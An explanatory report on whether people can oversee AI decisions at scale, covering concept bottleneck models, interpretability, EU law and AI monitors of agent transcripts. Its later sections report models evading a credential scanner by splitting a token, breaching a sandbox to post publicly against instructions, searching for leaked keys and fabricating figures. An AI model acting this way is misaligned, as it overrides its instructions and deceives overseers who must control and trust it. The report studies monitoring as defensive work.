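# Can people oversee AI decisions at scale by reading the systems' intermediate steps?

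## What it means to oversee AI by reading its intermediate steps

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns the job to particular people, trains them, and judges the result by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. Most overseers see only a system's inputs and outputs. Some systems also produce intermediate steps that a person can read, and researchers have proposed checking these as well as the answer. Checking the steps may work well for one decision but still fail for a system that makes a million decisions a day.

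### One email, four kinds of evidence

A decision, in this report, is one output or action of an AI system that someone could review on its own. Examples include a classifier's label marking an email as fraudulent, an answer to a question, and a command that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) sends to a computer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to sort ten emails each into legitimate and fraudulent, and varied how much of the AI system's working they could see.

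Some participants had no help, and others saw only the model's label. If a reviewer sees only an email and the label "fraudulent", and disagrees with the label, nothing on the screen helps them find out whether they or the model missed something.

A third group saw the label and six concepts: problem alert, time pressure, attachment interaction, update notification, operational tone and reply request. Each concept appeared in a box that was blue if the model had detected it and grey if it had not. The model computes its label from these concepts, and a fourth group could also switch a concept on or off and have the model recompute the label. Seeing the concepts lets reviewers identify which one they disagree with. If "time pressure" is blue for an email that sets no deadline, for example, the model has probably made an error, which a reviewer in the fourth group could correct by switching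 the concept off.

A language model could do the same job with written reasoning. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it answers or acts, a reasoning model writes out its working in ordinary language, called a chain of thought. In this invented example, it might write that the sender claims to be the payroll department, that the link leads to an unrelated domain, and that payroll doesn't need anyone's password. The reviewer can check the facts in this argument against the email, whereas the concept model only answered six yes-or-no questions that its designers had chosen in advance.

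Beneath the text are the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers hold as it processes each token. The network computes its output from these lists, but nobody can read them directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates an activation into text. When a model was completing a couplet, for instance, the translation contained the rhyme word "rabbit" before the model had reached the end of the line. For the fraudulent email, a reviewer would get a description for each token they picked out. It might mention pressure on the recipient or an imitation of a bank, even if the chain of thought mentioned neither.

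A readable representation is something an AI system produces between its input and output that a person can read. Concepts, chains of thought and translated activations are all examples.

### Readable, faithful and short enough

People often conflate three questions about a system's intermediate steps: whether a person can read them, whether they are faithful, and whether anyone has time to read them. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

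Readability depends on the words and on the reader. In a companion study, Bogani and colleagues asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart using concepts such as "striped chest", which anyone can look for in the photograph. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is more a matter of opinion, and two careful reviewers may well disagree. Only trained researchers could interpret the output of Anthropic's earlier tools for studying activations.

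Faithfulness is how accurately a readable representation describes what produced the decision. The concept model is highly faithful in its last step because it calculates the label from the six boxes, but a reader can't see why a particular box turned blue. A chain of thought has no comparable guarantee, because a model can write one that doesn't match the computation behind its answer. Translations of activations can also be wrong. Anthropic found some that attributed phrases to a text that did not contain them, including a line about a white jacket. A reader can catch that kind of mistake by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no original to check it against.

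Easily understood explanations can make people's decisions worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that explanations improve oversight among the "flawed assumptions" it identifies. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. The clinicians chose less accurately when software recommended the wrong treatment and added a limited but easily understood explanation.

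A reviewer can take in six boxes in seconds, but a natural language autoencoder, the pair of models Anthropic uses for translation, generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, a 200-token email would yield 60,000 tokens of description from a single layer, about the length of a short novel. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the method over every token of a long transcript, even without counting the time needed to read the output.

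### What the person is there to do

Oversight covers several different jobs. Most people picture a human in the loop, who approves each decision before it takes effect. For example, the email stays in quarantine until an analyst confirms the label. A human on the loop watches while the system acts and steps in when something looks wrong. Here the filter deletes messages by itself, and the analyst can restore one or switch the filter off. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues draw this distinction in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the 2025 seminar, and add that the human may watch every output or only selected samples.

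People can also govern a system without looking at most of its decisions. They set rules, such as which senders to trust and the confidence threshold for deleting a message, then study aggregates such as the share of mail blocked each week or the number of complaints. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer looks for drift in the model's behaviour over many cases and eventually retrains it. Some harms, such as rejecting applications from one group more often than another, can be detected only by looking across many cases.

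An approver would read the concepts or the reasoning for every case. Someone who reviews aggregates might instead count how often "time pressure" appears in legitimate mail that the filter blocked, without opening any emails.

The jobs also go wrong in different ways. If people must approve everything, the system can go no faster than they do. Watching requires steady attention to a process that is nearly always fine, and people are bad at that. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, who was there to watch and take over, had a television show playing on her phone. By the time a person who works from weekly figures sees an odd number, the wrong decisions behind it have already taken effect. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective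 control over AI agents, whose outputs directly change files, accounts or machines.

### When review is more than a signature

To review a decision meaningfully, a person needs evidence about it, enough time to examine it, the competence to judge it, and the authority to change the outcome. Published lists of these conditions differ slightly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), drawing on earlier academic work, lists the technical means to intervene, relevant information, real freedom to override the decision, and intentions that fit the role. It treats time as something the organisation must provide.

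Poland's public employment service fell short on all of these. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal power to override the result, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and outputs presented in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, the problem was more one of incentives. Staff were responsible for validating the notices, but management set targets for volume, and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

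The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these lessons into points an organisation can verify, including whether each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during it, whether reviewers can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and whether anyone plants errors to test whether reviewers notice them. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly has a design fault and should stay out of production until its makers have dealt with it.

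A reviewer who has all of this may still approve decisions too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This happens partly because people stop looking for contrary evidence once they have an answer, and time pressure makes it worse. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

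Readable steps could make a reviewer more or less likely to question an AI's decision. A list of detected concepts gives the reviewer something specific to doubt, but the reviewer may also trust the list too readily.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and policing. (An ordinary email filter would most likely fall outside it.) Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

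- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of decisions per reviewer. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Langer and colleagues note that Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

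None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks as reasons. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

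### Two problems called scalable oversight

Researchers use "scalable oversight" for two different problems. One, described by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, is supervising systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. Even with plenty of time, an overseer might not be able to tell whether a single piece of medical advice is sound. Their experiment roughly recreated this problem by asking people to answer specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story within five minutes, while allowing them to consult an unreliable chat assistant. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, with only four people per task.

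Amodei and colleagues had used the phrase "scalable oversight" earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), for the problem of making good use of limited human attention while training a system. People might evaluate a small fraction of its decisions, or supply information about the decisions in aggregate, or give rough hints about the right evaluations. The difficulty here is quantity, since no team can read ten million suspicious emails, even if a careful person can form a view on one. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate among the reasons scalable oversight is needed. The two compound, because harder decisions take longer to review. Bowman's story task involves some of both, since the text would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

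Once a system is in use, people's limited attention restricts how much of its work they check, however legible the steps are. This limit has also been studied less than legibility. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no published work on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, such as when AI systems write the code and run the experiments in AI research. It also reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

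There are three kinds of proposals for coping with the shortage. In the first, people read and correct the steps themselves, and systems are built so that a corrected step changes the answer. In the second, AI monitors read the steps and flag suspicious cases for people to judge. The third, which is the most restrictive, would limit AI work to what people can understand, even if that means AI does less or works more slowly.

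## The view that people should read and correct the steps of each decision

People who think humans should read and correct the steps themselves mostly have in mind decisions with a lot at stake for one person, such as bail, benefits and medical diagnosis. For these decisions, they want developers to build readable systems from the start.

### Why Rudin rejects explanations added afterwards

Developers often train a model that nobody can follow and then fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on such pairs. If the simple model matched the complicated one in every case, it could replace the complicated one. But if it matches only 90% of the time, for example, it misdescribes a tenth of the decisions, and the user can't tell which.

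Even an explanation that always predicts a system's output correctly may compute it differently from the system. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that includes race could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never used race.

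Rudin wants models that are interpretable by design, meaning that developers restrict their form until a person can follow the actual calculation. For tables of data this often means very few terms, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. On records from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

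- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three priors.

A judge can see at once that these rules leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Short lists also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries contains at least one error about 73% of the time.

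Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. A readable model let the team find faults in the data and improve accuracy by more than that. She accepts that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that some field might need a black box, though she had not come across such a field.

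She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), puts the burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. The evidence for these proposals is strongest where each input already means something to a person, as age and prior offences do. Individual pixels in a photograph don't have that kind of meaning, so a list of three rules about them could not diagnose arthritis.

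### Whether a human official is easier to inspect

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI with the civil servants whose work it might take over. A claims examiner who refuses a disability benefit records reasons in the file, but no one can check that those reasons produced the refusal. Even the examiner may not know whether they did, since people often misreport what influenced their judgements. Courts therefore review the written reasons rather than the examiner's actual thinking, and officials learn to write files that will pass review.

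Caputo writes that AI systems are "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not". Researchers can examine which of a network's internal features respond to which inputs. A reviewer might one day be able to confirm that a system considered an alternative proposed by a member of the public, whereas today a court can confirm only that the agency wrote a reply. If such checks became reliable, agencies could drop some of the procedures that exist only because nobody can observe an official's reasoning.

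Caputo calls this possibility speculative and says that current techniques give limited insight into large models. The argument also depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of what it covers, which may not happen. If audit costs rise in proportion, the proposal only adds another layer of paperwork. Caputo also doesn't expect people to read everything, because agencies make millions of determinations a year. The argument therefore supports building on AI's inspectability but gives little support to human review of each case.

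Rudin's objection also applies here. An analysis of a finished network is an after-the-fact account, and it may be wrong. Concept bottleneck models, such as the email classifier with six boxes, avoid this problem in their last step.

### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into one that works through named concepts. It has two parts. An encoder, g, takes the input x, such as an x-ray, and gives a score to each concept on a fixed list, such as "bone spurs". A predictor, f, takes those scores and nothing else, and computes the answer:

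y = f(g(x))

The predictor, f, never receives the x-ray, which is why the concepts are a bottleneck. To correct the model, a person replaces a wrong score with the right value and f runs again.

Suppose an email filter has a single concept, "time pressure", worth 1 if the email has it and 0 if not. The predictor computes

score = −1 + 2 × (time pressure)

and passes the score through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), which turns any number into a probability. If the encoder detects time pressure, the score is 1 and the probability of fraud is 0.73. A reviewer reads the email, finds no deadline in it, and sets the concept to 0. The score becomes −1 and the probability falls to 0.27, so the email now counts as legitimate. The correction fixes this one email and leaves the encoder unchanged, so the next email with similar wording may set off the same false detection.

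Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values in the training data. In sequential training, developers train g first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. When λ is small, the model can predict the concepts less accurately if doing so improves its answers.

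| Training | X-ray error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept training | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Before any correction, then, accuracy with the bottleneck was no lower on x-rays and a few points lower on birds. Correction changed the ranking of the training methods. Independent training gave the best x-ray results once all ten concepts were set to their true values, because f had learned from true values and was now receiving them. With joint training at a λ of 0.01, putting in the true x-ray concepts made the grades slightly less accurate. A developer who picks the model with the best uncorrected accuracy may therefore pick one that people can't usefully correct.

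Reading concepts out of an ordinary network worked less well. Koh and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internals of a standard bird classifier, and the detectors got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. It is also unclear how a person could change one concept inside the ordinary network without disturbing others.

### From bird attributes to ImageNet and language models

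The original method needs people to label every concept in the training data, which is expensive. Later versions use other AI models for much of the labeling, and this has let them scale to ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand photo categories.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a language model to propose concepts for each category and an object detector to look for them in the training images. Their system builds on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It converts both the image and the name of each category into concept scores, then picks the category whose concepts match best, counting only the five that contribute most. It classified 81.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83.9% for a standard classifier on top of CLIP. The gap was wider when the system used a general list of 15,000 concepts and had no training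 on the target task. In that setting, its accuracy on bird species was 36.3%, compared with 62.3% for CLIP.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does without the fixed list. One model writes several captions for each photograph, a filter deletes any category names, and a separate text classifier guesses the category from the remaining words alone. The system reached 73.9% on ImageNet. To find out which phrases mattered, the researchers deleted them one at a time and measured how far the classifier's score for the right category fell.

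Concept layers are also used in language models, such as CB-LLM (2025), which Shi and colleagues cite. In a related design, the typed decision model, a language model chooses from set answers to fixed questions, giving each answer a probability, and a rule turns the answers into an action. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that this design is a concept bottleneck in which the questions are the concepts. A typed decision model can decide, for example, whether an AI agent may take its next step. A reviewer could see that the model answered "yes" to "Did the user ask for this file to be deleted?" and overrule it. However, the reasons for the model's answer remain as hidden as in any other language model.

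### Corrections made by software that knows the answer

Studies that report gains from correcting concepts often involve no human reviewer. In the x-ray experiment, replacing just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, but the replacements came from the dataset's labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic because they assume experts never misidentify a concept. They also acknowledge that showing a benefit for real radiologists would require careful human studies.

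Some later simulations make even more generous assumptions about what the person knows. Cagliyan and colleagues use the term "human intervention" for a program that adds the top-ranked phrase for the photograph's true category to the caption. A person who knew which phrase to add would already know the answer. Adding the phrase raised accuracy on the 20 most error-prone categories by 12 to 14 percentage points.

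Shi and colleagues raised the scores of concepts labeled as present, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. The edits fixed 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels, so it depends on editing the right concepts. But the object detector that labeled the training images searched only for concepts belonging to each photograph's true category. If the test images were labeled the same way, their labels also contained a strong hint about the answer.

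These results are best read as an estimate of what a flawless reviewer could achieve. They show that the predictor responds sensibly to true concepts, which is necessary for human correction to work, but they don't show whether people supply true concepts.

### Information hidden in the concept scores

Critics of concept bottlenecks worry most about leakage, where the scores carry information that their names don't describe. In the email example, suppose the encoder outputs a score anywhere between 0 and 1, and the screen shows a blue box for everything above 0.5. A score of 0.55 gives a fraud probability of 0.52 and a score of 0.95 gives 0.71, but the reviewer sees the same blue box for both. During joint training, the encoder could learn to raise the score slightly for emails from certain domains. The sender would then affect the filter's decision, while the screen showed only "time pressure".

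Leakage can make corrections harmful. Skirzyński and colleagues built an artificial task, sorting cartoon robots into two types, so that they knew exactly which body parts determined the type. When another AI model had labelled the concepts for training, the standard bottleneck was right 72% of the time. After the researchers replaced every concept they judged uncertain with its true value, it was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they instead rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1, which changed none of its yes-or-no answers but removed the decimals its predictions had depended on.

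High accuracy also doesn't show that a model's concept names mean anything. Shi and colleagues note that, with enough concepts, a simple classifier can recover nearly the original predictions even from a concept layer with random weights.

Defenders reply that developers can close the channel by training the two parts separately and passing only yes-or-no values between them, although Cagliyan and colleagues report that earlier work found this significantly reduced accuracy. Their captions also stop visual information from bypassing the text, because the classifier receives only words that a person can read. But a reader and the classifier may still give different weight to those words, and five captions take longer to read than six boxes.

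### Missing concepts and unreliable labels

A person can't correct a concept that isn't on the developers' list. In one version of the robot task, the training examples included only six of ten foot shapes, and the list had one concept for each of those six. When a robot had an unfamiliar foot, all the foot concepts were correctly marked "absent", and no concept recorded whether the foot was pointed or flat, which was what mattered for the classification. Even with perfect corrections, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Overall, it stayed about two points below an ordinary neural network, which scored 88%. With the right list of concepts, the corrected model scored about four points higher than the network.

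Designers can try to make up for gaps in the list of concepts by letting some information flow from the input straight to the predictor. Koh and colleagues warn that this undermines correction, because the extra channel may carry the concept that the person has just changed. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that pass on extra information, and none of them beat the ordinary network when the foot concept was missing. Writing better lists is more promising, and it is easiest in fields such as radiology where experts already share a checklist.

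Labels cause problems even when the list of concepts is complete. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 used the same bird dataset, whose attributes are partly noisy, missing or subjective. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the dataset by majority vote, so if most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. This makes the training data more consistent, but the label treated as correct may then differ from what a reviewer sees in the photograph.

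Reviewers make mistakes too. In the robot task with the right list, the model scored 84.5% alone. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised this to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot. The score rose less when the expert could correct up to three concepts (86.6%) or any number (86.0%), because many of the extra corrections replaced right values with wrong ones. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time recovered only 11% of the possible gain, compared with the expert's 42%. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much they will help, which depends on whether they are reliable on the concepts the model most often gets wrong.

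### More concepts than anyone can check

The bird model has 112 concepts, but according to Rudin, a person can keep only about seven in mind. Researchers have responded with correction budgets, which are rules for choosing the few concepts a person should check.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the concepts in a fixed order before training. At each step they add the concept with the highest value of

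(information about the answer) − (average overlap with the concepts already chosen)

Once "red breast" is on the list of concepts, "red chest" adds almost no information, so beak shape comes next. A single model then learns separate predictors for the first 8, 16, 32 and so on. Using 32 concepts instead of 112 lowered accuracy on birds only from 73.2% to 71.8%. When a program supplied the true values of the first 16 concepts, accuracy rose to 88.7%, and with the first 32 it reached 98.5%.

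The paper's main claim is that the expected number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts, so doubling the list would add only a fixed amount of work. For this to hold when each group of concepts is twice as large as the one before, the chance of needing to go one group deeper must halve each time. In general, if groups grow by a factor r and that chance is multiplied by γ each time, logarithmic growth requires γ = 1/r. A smaller γ means less work, and a larger one makes the work grow as a power of the length of the list.

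On the bird data, Chen and colleagues estimated γ at 0.96, with a curve that explained about half of the variation. For groups that double, the condition requires 0.5. Taken at face value, 0.96 means the work grows almost in proportion to the number of concepts. If the estimate came from counting single concepts rather than doubling groups, it doesn't test the condition.

The most striking result is also the weakest. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the model predicted whether annotators had called a face attractive, and three corrections out of 40 brought it close to perfect accuracy. But the published ranking of concepts lists "Attractive" first, so the first correction may have supplied the answer. On a dataset with 256 concepts, accuracy began to recover only after about 125 corrections.

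Limits on checking look more useful when the model can also decline to answer. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check completed Sudoku grids, where each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks is a concept and the grid is valid only if all 27 are. The models had to be right 99% of the time on the grids they decided, and passed the rest to a simulated person. An ordinary network could decide 2.6% of the grids. The standard concept model decided 80% alone, and 84% when the person could check up to three concepts on each grid it had passed over. With no limit on checks it decided 88.5%, but the share of work saved, after subtracting the checks, fell from 82% to 74.5%. Results varied a good deal between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

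The same experiment shows how small errors add up over a long list of concepts. If each of the 27 concepts has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 24% of grids contain at least one error, and a 3% chance raises that to 56%. Blurring the images made each concept detector only a few points less accurate, but it cut the share of grids the standard model could decide without help from 80% to 59%. With up to three checks per undecided grid, the share decided rose to 71%.

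## The view that AI should read the steps and people should judge what it flags

Even if reviewers see only three concepts per case, somebody still has to open every case. Supporters of a second approach want an AI monitor, a model that reads another system's transcripts or internal signals, to check every case and pass a small number to people.

### Why let an AI read first

The argument starts with the amount there is to read. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a monitor that reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions at OpenAI in five months. About 1,000 of them, fewer than one in 10,000, set off an alert of moderate severity, which a person then had to examine. No team could have read the rest, and if most were as routine as they looked, people would have learned very little from reading them.

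A monitor also applies the same instructions to its millionth transcript as to its first, whereas people lose concentration. It may also catch problems that people miss. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models search real conversations for user responses that suggested the assistant had done something wrong. The models found some problems that the users had not noticed.

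People can then spend their time on questions that a transcript may not settle, such as whether an employee gave the agent permission or whether a project should stop.

OpenAI runs its internal oversight this way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written partly by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends investing in monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, who led the 2022 experiment with the unreliable chat assistant, endorsed the paper. Anthropic also runs separate safety classifiers, according to the forum post *Rogue AI agents*.

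The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the approach with reservations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one advanced AI agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by setting off automated safeguards or a human review, but adds that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood".

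### From a recorded session to a human decision

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of what a monitoring pipeline has to deal with. A model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner didn't detect the whole string.

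The pipeline starts with software that records the user's request, the chain of thought, each command and each result. If an agent works through a tool that nobody logs, the later stages have no record of that work to examine.

Next, the monitor reads the record. In the system Tarre describes, OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to check the agent's tool use and reasoning for behaviour that didn't fit the user's intent or the company's security rules. In the token case, the commands alone would have shown some odd handling of text, but the agent's reasoning and its comments to the user made it explicit that the purpose was to get around the scanner. The monitor also needs to see the whole session, since splitting a string in two is harmless by itself. OpenAI concluded from such cases that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough.

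The monitor then gives the session a score or severity level, and the developer sets the threshold at which a session goes to review. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also sends more harmless sessions to review.

A second filter thins these out before anyone sees them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, sets out four automated layers:

- activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's activations;
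- a model-based reviewer;
- an investigative agent;
- an automated investigation.

Only after these comes the part headed "human response".

Some invented figures show why a developer would stack checks like this. Suppose a fast first check passes on 1% of a million sessions, and two slower checks each dismiss 90% of what they receive. People then review 100 sessions instead of a million. But a real problem reaches them only if every check passes it on. If each of the three checks passes on 90% of the real problems it receives, and they make their mistakes independently, people see only about 73% of those problems.

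Sessions that the AI flags go into a queue for human review. In the March system, OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams investigated these sessions, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. Reviewers have to decide whether the agent broke a rule, how much it matters, and what to do about it. They might dismiss the alert, cancel a password or suspend the model.

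After the token case and others like it, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and later restored limited access. If a developer rewards a model during such training for producing transcripts that the monitor doesn't flag, the model may learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. OpenAI's October account has a section on monitoring agents without creating that incentive.

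The last stage is escalation, for cases that matter beyond the team that found them. OpenAI announced a procedure for this in September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case for review by safety and alignment teams. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can take it to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them.

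The procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what counts as an incident. The six incidents it disclosed that day included models uploading files to public hosting services, and a model searching public code for other people's leaked access keys, then making up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, almost a year before the public learned of it.

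### Reviewing afterwards and stepping in

The March system read sessions after they ended, within 30 minutes according to LLMBase. At that point people can still cancel a credential, restore a deleted file from a backup, or change the system so that the next session goes differently. They can't take back information that has already reached others.

OpenAI, for example, had told its long-running model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the submission. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. In this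 case the leak revealed a useful training trick, but the same sequence of actions could have released a customer's data.

Real-time monitoring can prevent such harm if the monitor recognises it in time. One kind checks each action before it runs and blocks the harmful ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. However, a check on a single action has little information to work with. The scanner that stopped the authentication token was a check of this kind, and the model found a way around it.

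OpenAI's newer monitor follows the session in real time. It can pause the work and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue. Pausing can stop a plan partway, but it doesn't undo the steps already taken. The user knows better than anyone what they asked for, but they also want the job finished, which may make them more lenient than a security team.

To test this monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran, so its low rating was partly due to luck.

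False alarms are more disruptive when monitoring happens in real time. A mistaken alert about a finished session takes some of a reviewer's time, while a mistaken pause stops an agent that may be hours into a task. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. Developers can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging finished sessions than for pausing live ones, and it makes sense to run both kinds of monitoring.

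In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. Before resuming its riskiest tests, it added real-time monitoring of its evaluations, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

### How much of OpenAI's work the monitors cover

In March the system covered OpenAI's standard internal deployments of coding agents. According to the October account, OpenAI was monitoring every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. In November the company said the system covered most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

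Having an AI read the steps first is therefore an established practice at one large developer. This practice is narrower than scalable oversight protocols, which *Comprehension Audits* could not find in production anywhere, because a monitor told to look for misconduct may not flag a session in which an agent followed every rule but reached the wrong answer.

In OpenAI's design, people mostly respond to what the automated layers find rather than reading the steps themselves. The company says the aim is to let them intervene before incidents escalate. They would learn about sessions that no layer flagged mainly through the audits of internal traffic that OpenAI also lists.

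### How a weaker model can supervise a stronger one

Developers have practical reasons to have a less capable model check a more capable one, even though this seems odd. Smaller models cost less to run on millions of transcripts, and a company may trust an older model that it has studied for longer.

Having an AI read the steps can work because many kinds of misconduct take skill to commit but very little to recognise. The long-running model needed an hour to find the hole in its sandbox, but a reader of the transcript only has to notice that the model posted to GitHub when it had been told to post to Slack.

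Developers can also give a monitor more computing time. A reasoning model that writes more before its verdict can reread the session, compare a command with the user's instructions, and consider innocent explanations. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor watching a strong agent did better as it got more computing time. Access to the agent's chain of thought also helped, and it increased the monitor's gain from each addition of computing time. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies improved the monitor's performance further.

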